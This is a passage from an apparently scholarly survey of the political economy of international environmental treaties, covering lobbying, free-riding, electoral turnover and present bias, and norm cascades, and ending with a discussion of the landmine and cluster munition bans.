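The green lobby mostly has the opposite effect on membership. It pays the government only for the extra cuts that its own pressure produces, because it would get the cuts that come from membership itself without paying. At γ = 0.5, if all those harmed by emissions belong to a green lobby and business has no lobby, the coalition shrinks from three members to two. Two equally strong lobbies cancel out in the choice of emissions but not in their effect on membership. With s and q both at 0.4, the treaty has six members and the world total is 130. A green lobby can enlarge the coalition only when γ is above 1/(1 + q), meaning that contributions count for more than welfare.

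These results depend heavily on the assumption that the government keeps the whole surplus. Harstad works through the opposite case, in which industry has all the bargaining power and the government ends up no better off than if it had refused the money, so contributions give it no reason to join. The required payments are also hard to believe. In the treaty of 15, the business lobby pays 225 times what it would pay if its government stayed out, and any industry facing such a bill would oppose the treaty before its government signed.

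### Lobbying over membership itself

Marchiori and colleagues therefore also study a game in which the lobbies first offer the government money to join the treaty or stay out. The government decides, and the lobbies pay. Members and outsiders then set emissions without further lobbying. The government can no longer use its membership to raise what the lobbies pay, because they make their offers before it commits.

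The effect of the business lobby reverses. Joining would oblige the country to cut emissions by m instead of 1, so the business lobby will pay up to its share of that extra cost to keep the country out. The green lobby will pay up to its share of the benefit to bring it in. With γ = 0.5, the largest treaty that governments will support has

m ≤ 4(1 + q)/(1 + s) − 1

members. A business lobby with s = 0.5 and no green opponent, which produced a treaty of 15 in the first game, now prevents any treaty at all. Any s above one third does the same. If only the greens lobby and all beneficiaries belong, the limit rises to seven members, and the total in a world of 100 states rises to 142. Equally strong lobbies cancel out and leave the bound at three.

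Real lobbies try to influence both decisions, and Marchiori and colleagues leave the combined effect for later work. Industry groups fought the Kyoto Protocol before most governments had ratified it, so the second game seems to fit controversial treaties better. The first fits better when a government joins with little public attention and industry starts lobbying only when the regulations arrive.

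### When lobbies differ between countries

In both games, every country has the same lobbies. If lobbies differ across countries, a government under strong green pressure may be willing to pay other states to take part, which is another way to enlarge a treaty.

Suppose that lobbies promise governments money for particular levels of emissions before governments decide whether to join a treaty, and that joining does not increase the payment. Each government then acts as though a unit of emissions cuts were worth some value v, which its green lobby raises. Each member cuts emissions by the sum of all the members' values, so a green lobby in one member state increases the cuts made by every other member. An industry lobby raises the cost of cutting emissions only for its own government.

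If members can make side payments, a treaty of m states can hold together as long as the gains of those that want to stay cover the losses of those that would rather leave. With equal costs, this requires

(sum of v²)/(sum of v)² ≥ (m − 2)/(2m − 3)

The left-hand side measures how concentrated the members' values are. If all m members have equal values, it is 1/m, and the coalition can again have at most three members. A coalition of four needs a concentration of at least 0.4, so if three governments value a unit at 1, the fourth has to value it at about 4.2 or more.

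If the green government values each unit of contribution at 5, it would lose 70.5 by leaving the treaty. Each of the other three members would gain 21.5 by leaving, or 64.5 in total, so the green government could pay them enough to stay and still be better off. Each member contributes 8 under the treaty, and in a world of 100 states this raises total contributions from 104 to 128.

A second green lobby can undo this. If it raises one of the other three values from 1 to 2, all the members have to make larger cuts, but the country that was paying for the treaty gets no more benefit per unit cut than before. The two remaining low-value members now need 58 between them to stay, and the treaty falls 3.5 short. Even the first green lobby doesn't help until it is strong enough. Raising one government's value from 1 to 2 in a group of four equals makes the group harder to hold together, because its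 partners' costs rise by more than its own incentive to stay.

An industry lobby's effect also depends on which country it is in. In the treaty with one very green member, lobbies that double the political cost of contributing in the other three countries reduce the surplus available for side payments from 6 to 2.25, because the green government's payments buy fewer cuts. A lobby of the same strength in the green country raises the surplus slightly, to 6.75. If all members value a unit of cuts equally, a stable treaty can have at most three members, however strong the industry lobbies are. Lobbies can bring a treaty of four closer to stability by shrinking everyone's commitments, but not enough to make it stable.

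Some green groups care mainly about what their own government does, for example because cutting greenhouse gases also cleans up local air. Such groups might seem to make a treaty harder to sustain, because they push their country to cut more, each further cut costs more than the last, and a member has to make more cuts than an outsider.

Nationally minded green lobbies raise contributions everywhere without changing which countries join. Suppose a lobby pays its government D for every unit the country contributes. The country then contributes D more, whether or not it is in the treaty. Membership of an ordinary treaty raises its contribution by a further (m − 1)a. Because the country starts from a higher level, this increase costs D(m − 1)a more than it would without the lobby, but the lobby's payments for the increase also come to D(m − 1)a. The two amounts cancel, so the government's incentive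 to stay in the treaty is unchanged.

Environmental lobbies that care about global emissions reward their government for cuts made abroad as well as at home. This makes leaving a treaty less attractive, because the remaining members would then cut less. But the other members also take these lobbies into account and cut more, which gives those members a stronger reason to leave. If every country has the same kind of lobby, a stable treaty still has at most three members. Concern for global emissions enlarges the treaty only when it is concentrated in a country willing to pay for the enlargement.

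### Simulations and the record of Kyoto

*The logic of two-level games with endogenous lobbying* (Haffoudhi, 2005) was among the first studies of how pressure groups affect the size of environmental agreements. Haffoudhi found that industry contributions could sustain a global agreement when countries are identical. Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, question her assumption that members maximise their combined political revenue, which implies that each government values the money lobbies pay to other governments. When members consider the harm they do to one another but not one another's contributions, only partial coalitions form, and a treaty of all countries is generally unstable.

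Simulations with realistic differences between countries are also discouraging. Altamirano Cabrera (2007), in *Influence of Political Pressure Groups on the Stability of International Climate Agreements*, added industry and environmental lobbies to STACO, a numerical model of climate coalitions. Lobby contributions could help bring about cooperation, but the resulting stable agreement "does little to tackle climate change". He also found that a member of a stable agreement can collect money from industry, which is at least consistent with the idea that a government can join a treaty and still profit from the treaty's opponents. But the simulations produced nothing like the jump to universal membership in the model of identical countries.

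How a government distributes the costs can change what industry lobbies for. Hagen and Schopf studied coalitions that tax carbon at home and charge imports for their carbon content, so that foreign producers do not gain an advantage. If the government returns the tax revenue to firms, industry lobbies for a higher international price for its product. This narrows the gap in taxes and welfare between members and outsiders, which weakens the incentive to free-ride. Larger coalitions can then be stable, with lower global emissions. Industry's commercial interest in the treaty is a more believable route to a larger coalition than the 225-fold increase in payments, though it is available only where the restrained activity produces traded goods and tax revenue.

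Evidence from Kyoto suggests that green groups helped bring countries into the protocol. According to Wangler and colleagues, Fredriksson and co-authors measured environmental lobbying by the number of organised environmental groups in a country, and found that countries with more groups were more likely to commit to the protocol. This contradicts the first game, in which green lobbies usually shrink the coalition, and fits the second, in which lobbies bid over membership.

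The same research found that corrupt countries were more likely to take part. The suggested explanation is that environmental groups in developing countries, some funded by international organisations, could influence corrupt governments more easily. Like Wangler and colleagues, I would be cautious about using this to support any lobbying model. Most lobbying is legal, unlike corruption, and European countries have powerful lobbies but little corruption. Developing countries also had no binding targets under Kyoto, so a green lobby that persuaded one of them to ratify had overcome little resistance from those who would pay.

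The United States may have rejected Kyoto simply because meeting its target would have cost more than voters were willing to pay. Böhringer and Vogt, whose work Wangler and colleagues also review, compared the cost of each country's target with what surveys suggested the median voter would pay, and found a particularly wide gap in the United States. Industry lobbying may have contributed to American reluctance, but a government that ignored every lobby and followed the median voter might still have stayed out.

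### Whether free-riding is the main obstacle

The models above add lobbies to a free-riding problem. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger argue that climate policy is above all a distributive conflict within each country, between those who would lose from it and those who would gain, and that free-riding is not the main problem. On this view, whether a government acts depends on whether supporters of climate policy win at home. If that is right, treaties designed to deter free-riding address the wrong problem.

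Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers for signs that governments hold back on climate policy because others might free-ride. They found little support for the strongest versions of that claim. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not a treaty was in place to deal with free-riding. Finland, Sweden and Norway, for example, introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before there was any climate treaty. The European Union started its emissions trading system in 2005, four years after the United States had rejected Kyoto. Aklin and Mildenberger also make the weaker claim that much of the remaining evidence fits free-riding and domestic conflict equally well.

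In a 2023 reply, *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, Kennard and Schnakenberg argue that this evidence does not count against free-riding, because theories of collective action do not generally predict that each country will make its policy depend on everyone else's.

The benchmark supports them on this point, because in it an outsider contributes the same amount whatever other states do. Early carbon taxes are therefore compatible with free-riding, as long as some of the benefit goes to the country that adopts them. The theory predicts that each state will do much less than would be best for all states together. To test that, we would need to know how much more governments would do if they counted the benefits to other countries, which we cannot learn from a list of policies adopted without a treaty.

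Some evidence also suggests that governments respond to one another. Wangler and colleagues report that Perrin and Bernauer found strategic interaction in the ratification of environmental treaties, with countries less likely to join when they saw others as competitors. Almer and Winkler found that countries expecting serious damage from climate change were more likely to sign Kyoto, and those facing high compliance costs less likely. The result on compliance costs does not favour either side, because high national costs give a government a reason to free-ride and its industries a reason to lobby.

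Domestic conflict and free-riding can both be important, and in the benchmark their effects multiply. Suppose there are 100 equal states with a = 1 and k = 0, each with a business lobby that halves its government's contribution. Each state contributes 0.5. Removing the lobbies alone would raise that to 1, full cooperation among the states alone would raise it to 50, and both together would raise it to 100.

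With so many equal states, free-riding accounts for far more of the shortfall than lobbying does. With only two, they would account for equal amounts. Lobbying would also matter relatively more if each state kept most of the benefit of its own restraint. The strong claim that free-riding is the wrong dilemma therefore needs evidence about how large the spillovers between countries are, but Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence is about how governments behave.

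Their argument still implies that a government can make cutting emissions politically easier by compensating coal regions or building up industries that profit from clean technology. The country then contributes more. Weakening an industry lobby also deepens the treaty, because the government then places more value on each unit of emissions cut. Neither step adds members unless the treaty itself changes which domestic groups win, as at the Bonn summit.

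### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

This sequence is hard to explain if the United States is a single actor with one fixed set of interests. The party in the White House changed, and so did the groups it answered to, but the damage that climate change would do to the country and the number of other members did not rise and fall with each new president.

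Free-riding also does not explain well why the United States left the Paris Agreement instead of doing less within it. Countries set their own targets under the agreement and face no financial penalty for missing them, so a government that wanted to benefit from other countries' efforts could have announced a weaker target and stayed. Leaving publicly made more sense as a message to domestic supporters. In his 2017 speech, Trump said that the agreement would cost American jobs, especially in coal, but he also complained that it allowed China and India to increase their emissions. A government whose real concern is an industry at home can thus find it useful to accuse other countries of free-riding.

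No other country had followed the United States out by the time the second withdrawal took effect. We would expect this from Aklin and Mildenberger's account, because other governments had their own domestic reasons for staying. But we would also expect it from the model of modest treaties. If 100 members each place a weight of 0.02 on one another's benefits, each contributes 2.98, and one departure lowers that by 0.02, or less than 1 percent, which is too small a change to detect in national climate policies. A smaller treaty is also easier to sustain, so one exit gives the remaining members no reason to leave.

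## Elections, turnover and treaties that bind later governments

The American exits from the Paris Agreement followed elections, and any government that negotiates a long treaty knows that its opponents may have to carry it out. This uncertainty can give a government a reason to sign, because governments often want their successors to do more for the long term than they do themselves.

### Why governments leave the work to their successors

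A party in office decides how to spend public money, so a dollar is worth more to it than when its opponents are spending it. Harstad calls the difference Δ, which grows as the parties disagree more about what to spend money on. Let p be the probability that the party now in office will hold power at a given later date. A dollar that the government gives up today costs it 1 + Δ. A dollar that the country gives up later costs it only 1 + pΔ on average, because an opponent may be the one who has to go without. The ratio of the two is the present-bias factor:

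β = (1 + pΔ)/(1 + Δ)

If Δ is 1 and the party has an even chance of holding power later, β is 0.75. A party that is certain to stay in power has a β of 1, meaning no bias. β cannot fall below p, however polarised the parties are.

To add this to the benchmark, let a be the value of a unit relative to the cost of contributions made after today. A government in office contributes βa − k but would like later governments to contribute a − k. With a = 1, k = 0 and β = 0.75, the government in office contributes 0.75 and would like the next to contribute 1, but the next faces the same temptation and also contributes 0.75.

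Harstad and Kessler (2024) point out in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* that the same inconsistency can have causes other than turnover. Individual politicians may be biased towards the present, or a government may be trying to serve citizens with different discount rates.

### How much present bias adds to a coalition

In Harstad and Kessler's model, governments sign a treaty today that takes effect in the next period. The signing government binds its successors without giving anything up yet. If the treaty took effect at once, it would be less attractive and have fewer members.

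They also drop the assumption that a contribution benefits every country equally. A unit is worth a at home and εa in each other country, where ε is the spillover share. Cutting greenhouse gases has an ε of 1, while protecting a wetland that migratory birds visit might have a much lower one. A treaty member contributes a(1 + (m − 1)ε) − k, and Harstad and Kessler give the largest stable membership as the whole part of

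2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/ε²)

With β = 0.75, this is 8 members at ε = 0.1, 5 at ε = 0.2 and 3 at ε = 1.

The first two numbers are too high, because the proof in the 2024 paper contains an algebra slip. Take the treaty of eight at ε = 0.1, with a = 1 and k = 0. Each member contributes 1.7. If one leaves, its own contribution falls to 0.75, which costs it 0.95 in benefits at home, and its partners' smaller contributions cost it another 0.07. But it saves 1.16 in costs, so it leaves. Near the end of the proof, the expression β² − 2β turns into −β². Without that slip, the bound is

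2 + √(1 + (1 − β)²/ε²)

which gives smaller coalitions.

| Spillover share (ε) | Stated bound at β = 0.75 | Corrected bound at β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

The direction of the result still holds. Present bias can enlarge a coalition, especially when the benefits are domestic, because the treaty then mainly commits a country to a policy that its own government already favours. As ε grows, members must contribute more for one another's sake, and that burden soon outweighs the value of binding a successor.

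At ε = 1, no value of β allows a fourth member, because even at β = 0 both formulas give 2 + √2, or about 3.4, which is less than 4. At β = 0.75, a fourth member requires an ε below about 0.14. If the governing party has at least an even chance of holding power later, β is at least 0.5, so a fourth member requires an ε below about 0.29, however polarised the country is.

For a pure global public good, turnover mostly does harm. With 100 states and β = 0.75, it lowers total contributions without a treaty from 100 to 75. A treaty of three raises the total to 81.75, with each member still contributing 3. Turnover makes the third member strictly prefer to stay instead of being indifferent, but 97 states remain outside.

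### Conventions with fixed duties

Present bias helps a treaty more when each member's required contribution is the same however many others join. In the benchmark, nobody would sign such a treaty, because the only reason to join is to make the other members contribute more, and joining this treaty doesn't do that. A present-biased government has another reason to sign, which is to bind its successors. It will accept any fixed contribution that is no further from its ideal than what its successors would contribute without the treaty. With β = 0.75, its ideal is 1 and its successors would contribute 0.75, so it will accept anything up to 1.25.

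This works at any spillover share, because each government weighs only its own country's policy. All 100 states can join, which raises the total from 75 to 125. That is well above what the ambitious treaty of three achieves, but far below the 10,000 that would be jointly best. The largest increase governments will accept is 2(1 − β)a each. Present bias can therefore produce a very broad but shallow treaty for a global public good.

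Harstad and Kessler (2025) illustrate their theory with conservation treaties such as the Ramsar Convention on Wetlands, which took effect in 1975 with 23 countries and now has 172. To join, a country must designate at least one wetland on its territory for protection, and this duty does not grow as others join. They also use the theory to explain why the Paris Agreement need not unravel when the United States leaves. If a government joined to bind its successors, an American exit does not remove that reason for staying.

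The commitment works only if a government cannot bind later governments by domestic law. If it could, a treaty on full terms would again have at most three members, and no government would sign a convention with fixed duties. Leaving the treaty must also be difficult or bring losses. A government in office bears the whole burden of this year's contribution, so it would rather contribute 0.75 now and let its successors honour the treaty. Suppose a breach ends the country's commitment for good, and governments value each period 0.9 times as much as the one before it. The most they would contribute is then about 1.19, slightly less than the 1.25 they would sign up to.

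But a breach may not end the commitment for good. The next government can rejoin, as the United States did with the Paris Agreement in 2021, and if everyone expects this, a government loses little by breaking the commitment. Harstad and Kessler accept that such a commitment may not survive renegotiation, but argue that involving other countries helps, because a government must then persuade them to forgive its own country's breach.

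### Turnover and the incentive to comply

In a treaty on full terms, a present-biased government cares less about future punishment, which makes a breach more tempting. But it also has more to lose if the treaty collapses, because its successors would go back to doing too little.

If the other members always respond to a breach by ending cooperation, the first effect dominates. With β = 0.75, a government then complies only if it values the next period, before any present bias, at least 0.57 times as much as this one, compared with 0.5 in the benchmark.

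The balance can change if punishment is uncertain. Harstad and Kessler give an example in which a breach ends cooperation only half the time, ε is 0.1 and governments value each period 0.9 times as much as the last. Governments with no bias would not comply with a full-terms treaty of any size. Up to 15 members would comply at β = 0.75 and up to 18 at β = 0.5, but the limit falls to 7 at β = 0.2, and compliance is impossible below about 0.11. Moderate turnover can therefore help sustain a treaty, but a government that expects to lose office very soon has little reason to care whether the treaty survives.

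### Treaties as protection from lobbies

A government may also want to commit itself against its own industries. As noted earlier, an organised industry invests in cleaner technology only if the government fixes its target in advance, which a treaty can do.

Suppose that an investment costing F would lower a country's cost parameter from k to zero, and that industry will make it only if the country joins a treaty. In Harstad's model, staying in the treaty then pays when

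(m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 2(ak − F)/a²

If the investment is worth exactly what it costs, the right side is zero and the limit is three members, as before. A more valuable investment raises the limit. The right side has to reach 3 for a fourth member and 8 for a fifth.

On its own, the country contributes a − k. If contributions cannot be negative, the formula applies only when k is at most a. Its right side is then below 2, which rules out a fourth member. A country with k above a would contribute nothing on its own, which changes the condition, but the limit is still three members as long as contributing nothing has no cost.

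Harstad avoids this limit by allowing negative contributions. That can make sense for emissions if countries measure contributions from a baseline they are free to exceed. With a = 1, k = 2 and F = 0.25, the right side is 3.5 and four members are stable. But the country would exceed the baseline if it stayed outside, and the new technology would have to lower its uncontrolled emissions by twice as much as the government would cut them without a treaty. Where contributions cannot be negative, commitment against lobbies gives the existing three members a stronger reason to stay but does not bring in a fourth. The larger coalitions that Marchiori and colleagues find depend on the money governments collect from lobbies, not on investment.

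Governments can also protect a policy without a treaty. Harstad cites work by Aklin and Urpelainen in which green governments support renewable energy partly to create firms that will defend climate policy later. The better this works, the less a government needs a treaty to protect the policy.

### Treaties designed to win elections

In the models discussed so far, incumbents take their chances of reelection as given. Battaglini and Harstad (2020) argue in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that incumbents also use treaties to improve those chances. In their model, a home country pollutes a foreign one. The home country's green party finds complying with a treaty less burdensome than the median voter does, and its brown party finds it more burdensome. The incumbent negotiates the treaty and the sanction for breaking it. The winner of the next election then decides whether to comply.

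Suppose complying costs the green party 1, the median voter 2 and the brown party 3. If the sanction is above 3, both parties would comply, and if it is below 1, neither would. Either way, they would act alike, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer one of them. If the sanction is between 1 and 3, only the green party would comply. Battaglini and Harstad call a treaty with a sanction in this range a weak treaty.

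A green incumbent wants a sanction just under 3. The median voter would then rather comply, at a cost of 2, than suffer the sanction, and so favours the green party, the only one that will comply. A brown incumbent wants a sanction just over 1. The voter would then rather suffer the sanction than comply, and so favours the brown party. Either way, the voter has about one unit at stake. If each unit shifts the probability of winning by ten percentage points, an incumbent with an even chance of reelection raises it to 60 percent. The country then complies with probability 0.6 if the green party negotiated the treaty and 0.4 if the brown party did.

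An incumbent will do this only if it values office highly enough. Suppose that compliance is worth 4 to the foreign country and that the sanction is a payment to that country, so it causes no joint loss. A green incumbent and the foreign government together gain 3 from a strong treaty, which both parties would honour, but expect only 1.8 from the weak one. The weak treaty is worth signing if the incumbent values another term at more than 12, four times the joint gain from the strong treaty. Lowering the stakes does not lower this threshold, because a less important treaty also moves fewer votes. If voters respond twice as strongly, the threshold falls to 4.5.

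When holding office is valuable enough, incumbents of both parties sign weak treaties, even when having no treaty would be better. They also promise too much, because an incumbent who thinks a brown successor might do less than the treaty requires will raise the target to compensate. Incumbents may also rely on green technology instead of sanctions, investing just enough that the green party would comply and the brown party would not.

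The same idea works in the benchmark if governments choose how reliably the treaty detects and punishes breaches. Take the treaty of three in which each member contributes 2 more than it would alone, and suppose governments value the next period 0.8 times as much as this one. A green party with a cost parameter of −0.5 complies if the chance of punishment is at least 8 percent, while a brown party with a parameter of 0.5 complies only if it is at least 75 percent. A median voter with a parameter of 0 would want to comply if the chance is at least 25 percent. A green incumbent would therefore want the chance of punishment to be slightly below 75 percent, and a brown incumbent would want it slightly above 8 percent. The treaty's membership and promised depth are the same in both cases, but whether a member complies depends on which party wins its next election.

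This conflicts with the desire to bind successors. A government that wants its successor to comply should make the treaty as strong as possible, but a strong treaty gives the government no electoral advantage over an opponent who would also comply. Which motive prevails depends on how much the government cares about the policy compared with staying in office.

Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, assumes that the next government decides whether to ratify a treaty, not whether to comply with it, and reaches a different conclusion about ambition. A green party will ratify most treaties that a brown incumbent negotiates, because it prefers even a modest treaty to none. A brown party will ratify a green incumbent's treaty only if the two parties do not differ too much. In a polarised country, a green incumbent therefore often has to ask for less than it wants, whereas Battaglini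 and Harstad expect it to promise more than it would without an election. The overambitious promises in their model make more sense when ratification is already secure, or when an incumbent will risk losing the treaty to win votes.

### Signatures and compliance in practice

In their 2016 working paper, Battaglini and Harstad test the predictions that democracies sign more environmental treaties and that those treaties achieve less. They cover 151 countries and 31 agreements opened for signature between 1976 and 2001. More democratic countries were more likely to sign within the first five years, even after controlling for fixed differences between countries or between treaties. Newswise describes the same pattern in its account of the published article and adds that the United States signed 11 agreements between 1989 and 2011 but ratified none of them within a reasonable time.

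The link between democracy and signing is fairly well supported, but it does not show why democracies sign. Their governments may want to bind their successors, as Harstad and Kessler suggest, or to gain an electoral advantage. Their voters may care more about the environment, and their veto players may make their promises more credible.

The evidence on what happens after signing is weaker. Battaglini and Harstad studied seven treaties on cross-border air pollution and the carbon dioxide emissions of 143 countries from 1960 to 2011. In simple regressions, signing a treaty was associated with larger emission reductions in democracies than elsewhere, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Once they controlled for fixed differences between countries, signing was associated with smaller reductions in democracies, as the theory predicts. The second comparison is better because democracies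 differ from other countries in many ways that affect emissions. But a result that reverses when controls are added needs confirmation, and a country's carbon dioxide emissions are at best an indirect measure of whether it complied with a treaty on air pollution.

The Kyoto Protocol provides more direct examples of compliance depending on elections. Canada's Liberal government accepted a 6 percent cut from 1990 emissions and ratified the protocol. The Conservatives took office in 2006 and largely ignored the target, and Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011. In Australia, a conservative government signed the protocol but did not ratify it, and Labor did so after winning the 2007 election. New Zealand's conservatives negotiated the protocol, Labour ratified it, and the conservatives declined a second round of binding targets after returning to power.

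These cases show that the parties treated Kyoto differently, but not that incumbents designed it with that in mind. The best evidence of design comes from the United States. Its negotiators had aimed to return emissions to 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore pushed them towards the 7 percent cut. Battaglini and Harstad cite interviews in which a senior official said that Gore, who was planning to run for president in 2000, expected climate policy to win votes. If so, Gore had an electoral reason to make the promise despite the Senate's opposition, although he lost the election to Bush.

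Elections also affect when governments join treaties. According to research by Cazals and Sauquet that Harstad reviews, developed countries tend to postpone ratification until after an election, while developing countries often ratify before one, partly because they can expect international support in return. The number of countries that have joined may therefore reflect the electoral calendar as well as their willingness to act. Elections can lead more countries to sign a treaty but make them less likely to carry it out, especially when the governments writing the enforcement rules expect to campaign on the result.

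## How norms spread between states

Domestic ratifiers, lobbies and voters influence a government, but so do other governments, partly through shared ideas about how a state ought to behave. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as being a state, or a European state. Breaking a norm brings disapproval, so governments that break one usually try to justify themselves. The United States, for example, gave reasons for keeping landmines in South Korea, which it probably would not have done if nobody had objected to mines.

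A government may follow a norm because of the consequences, expecting to gain praise or avoid punishment. It may also act from appropriateness, doing what it believes a state like itself is supposed to do in that situation. The benchmark can include the first motive in the payoff. A state with the second motive does not compare payoffs, so it joins regardless of what the others do.

States that join from conviction do not necessarily attract others. If ten of them form a treaty on full terms (a = 1), an eleventh state that weighs gains against losses would gain 20 and lose 60 by joining, so it would stay out. A norm can spread beyond the convinced states only if it changes the other states' calculations.

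### Three stages and a tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt a new standard. They act from empathy, altruism or belief in the cause, and usually work through an organisation. Henry Dunant, for example, a Swiss banker who had seen the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention.

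In the second stage, the norm cascade, governments that have adopted the standard, international organisations and networks of campaigners press the remaining governments to follow. They use praise and censure, sometimes backed by material sanctions. Governments give in because they want other states to see them as legitimate, because they want to belong, or because their leaders want to be well thought of. Legitimacy abroad also helps a government at home, since citizens judge it partly by what foreigners say about it.

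In the last stage, states take the norm for granted. Lawyers, soldiers and officials learn it in their training, and following it becomes a habit. For example, few people today argue about whether women should vote.

A tipping point separates the first two stages. Finnemore and Sikkink say norms rarely reach it before about a third of all states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to spread to twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed in 1930. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Up to 1930, no country had adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but some later adopters faced no such pressure.

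Which states adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, such as a major producer of a weapon that others want to ban. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, like South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them.

They offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis, and admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. The figure also comes from norms that succeeded. Many of the people who organised the suffrage campaign also organised the temperance campaign, which never reached a tipping point.

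All of this is consistent with states being rational. Finnemore and Sikkink describe norm entrepreneurs as sophisticated strategists who try to change what other people want. They therefore challenge the premises that states count only material welfare and have fixed preferences much more than the premise that states calculate.

### What staying outside would have to cost

One of the models mentioned earlier, from Hoel and Schneider's *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (1997), includes this kind of pressure. In it, a country faces a larger penalty for staying outside a treaty as more countries join. The penalty might be the discomfort of breaking a social norm, or exclusion from trade agreements. Finus interprets it as a loss of reputation.

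Their model has the same quadratic form as the benchmark, so the translation is easy. Call the cost of staying outside s. (This s has nothing to do with the organised share of business in the lobbying models.) A member of a treaty of m states stays if

2(m − 1)a² + s ≥ (m² − 1)a²/2

which means that s must be at least

a²(m − 1)(m − 3)/2

With s = 0 this gives three members, as before. The table shows the value of s that larger treaties need when a = 1. The last column divides s by the number of other members to show how much pressure each would have to contribute.

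| Members (m) | Each member's gain over no treaty | Cost of staying outside needed | Cost per other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 31.5 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 1,200.5 | 1,151.5 | 23.5 |
| 100 | 4,900.5 | 4,801.5 | 48.5 |

For a treaty on full terms to gain a fourth member, social disapproval has to hurt an outsider at least a third as much as the treaty benefits each member. That share rises to 78 percent for a tenth member and 98 percent for a hundredth.

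The parameter a cancels out of the benchmark's bound, but it matters here. If the problem becomes twice as serious, the s needed to hold a given number of members together quadruples. An s of 31.5 holds ten members together when a = 1 but only six when a = 2. Unless states also disapprove more strongly when the stakes are higher, a norm increases membership least where the problem is most serious.

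Could social pressure grow as fast as the table requires? The simplest assumption is that every member adds the same amount, c, by criticising the outsider or refusing to trade with it. The bound is then

m ≤ 3 + 2c/a²

so a treaty of any given size is possible, but only if each critic can do enough damage. Pressure that grew with the square of membership could do much better. With a = 1, if an outsider facing m − 1 members loses at least half of (m − 1)², no treaty is too large to hold together. Something like this might happen if campaigners concentrate on the last few holdouts, or if a standard that nearly everyone accepts carries more moral weight.

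In Hoel and Schneider's example with linear social pressure, 54 of 100 countries join. In the benchmark's units, the total rises to 2,962, compared with 106 without social pressure. But each member's disapproval lowers an outsider's payoff by about 25.5, a quarter of what a state gets when there is no treaty. Diplomatic criticism seldom does that much harm, though a trade embargo might.

They also find that members can weaken a norm by paying outsiders to cut emissions, because the payments make staying outside more attractive. In the same example, the coalition shrinks from 54 members to three, and the total falls from 2,962 to 397. They add that an official payment scheme might also weaken the pressure by making non-membership more respectable.

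Shallow terms make much smaller demands on a norm. If D is how much more each member does than it would alone, the cost of staying outside has to be at least

D(D − 2a)/2

however many members there are. Nothing is needed up to D = 2a, which is the modest treaty that all 100 states would join anyway. With an s of 1.5 each member can do 3 more instead of 2. That supports four members on full terms, for a total of 112, or all 100 states on modest terms, for a total of 400. In a modest treaty the norm adds depth, and on full terms it adds members as well.

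### Why a ban can tip

Under full terms, the burden of membership grows faster than the pressure to join. A ban is more like the Ramsar Convention in that its duty is fixed, since a state gives up a weapon once whether the treaty has 20 members or 150.

In the benchmark, a state that does D more than it would choose for itself loses D²/2 on balance. Suppose the duty is 2, so a state loses 2 by joining, and an outsider loses 0.06 for each member that disapproves of it. With 33 members an outsider loses 1.98 and no self-interested state joins, but with 34 it loses 2.04 and all the others join, which takes the total from 100 to 300. The 0.06 is chosen to put the tipping point at a third of the states. A smaller figure would mean more members were needed to reach it, and below about 0.02 there would be no tipping point, because even 99 members could not make the last outsider join. On full terms,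 the same 0.06 would not bring in even a fourth member.

A treaty with no members is also stable in this example, so someone has to get the first 34 states to join. Finnemore and Sikkink assign this role to norm entrepreneurs and domestic movements.

States also differ in how much they would give up under a ban, and critics of the norms literature can object that the ones with little to lose join first. Suppose that 60 of the 100 states never wanted the weapon, 30 would have to make a sacrifice of 2, and ten would have to make one of 10. The 60 join and give up nothing. Their disapproval then puts pressure of 3.6 on the other states, which is enough to bring in the 30. The last ten face pressure of 5.4 against a sacrifice of 10 and stay out. The treaty has 90 members but delivers only 60 of the 160 units of restraint that the ban was meant to achieve. The first 60 members contribute none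 of that restraint themselves, as the critics would point out, but in this example their membership persuades the next 30 to join.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The main tests of these ideas are two weapons bans. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans its members from ever using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they cannot attach reservations to the treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many of these bomblets fail to explode and remain dangerous for years.

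Earlier talks on landmines required the agreement of every state, including those that used mines most. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's states, supported a ban. France and Britain, both mine producers, began supporting it in the middle of the year, and 122 countries signed in December. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

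The timing fits a tipping point at one third, but a deadline of December 1997 would also have bunched the signatures. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, thinks the cascades on both weapons began earlier than the usual theory says and worked differently. In her account, governments joined early because they wanted to be leaders and because campaigners praised early joiners, while shaming laggards and copying peers mattered less at that point. She also argues that these norms took off because the great powers opposed them, whereas other scholars say norms need great-power backing or succeed despite great-power opposition.

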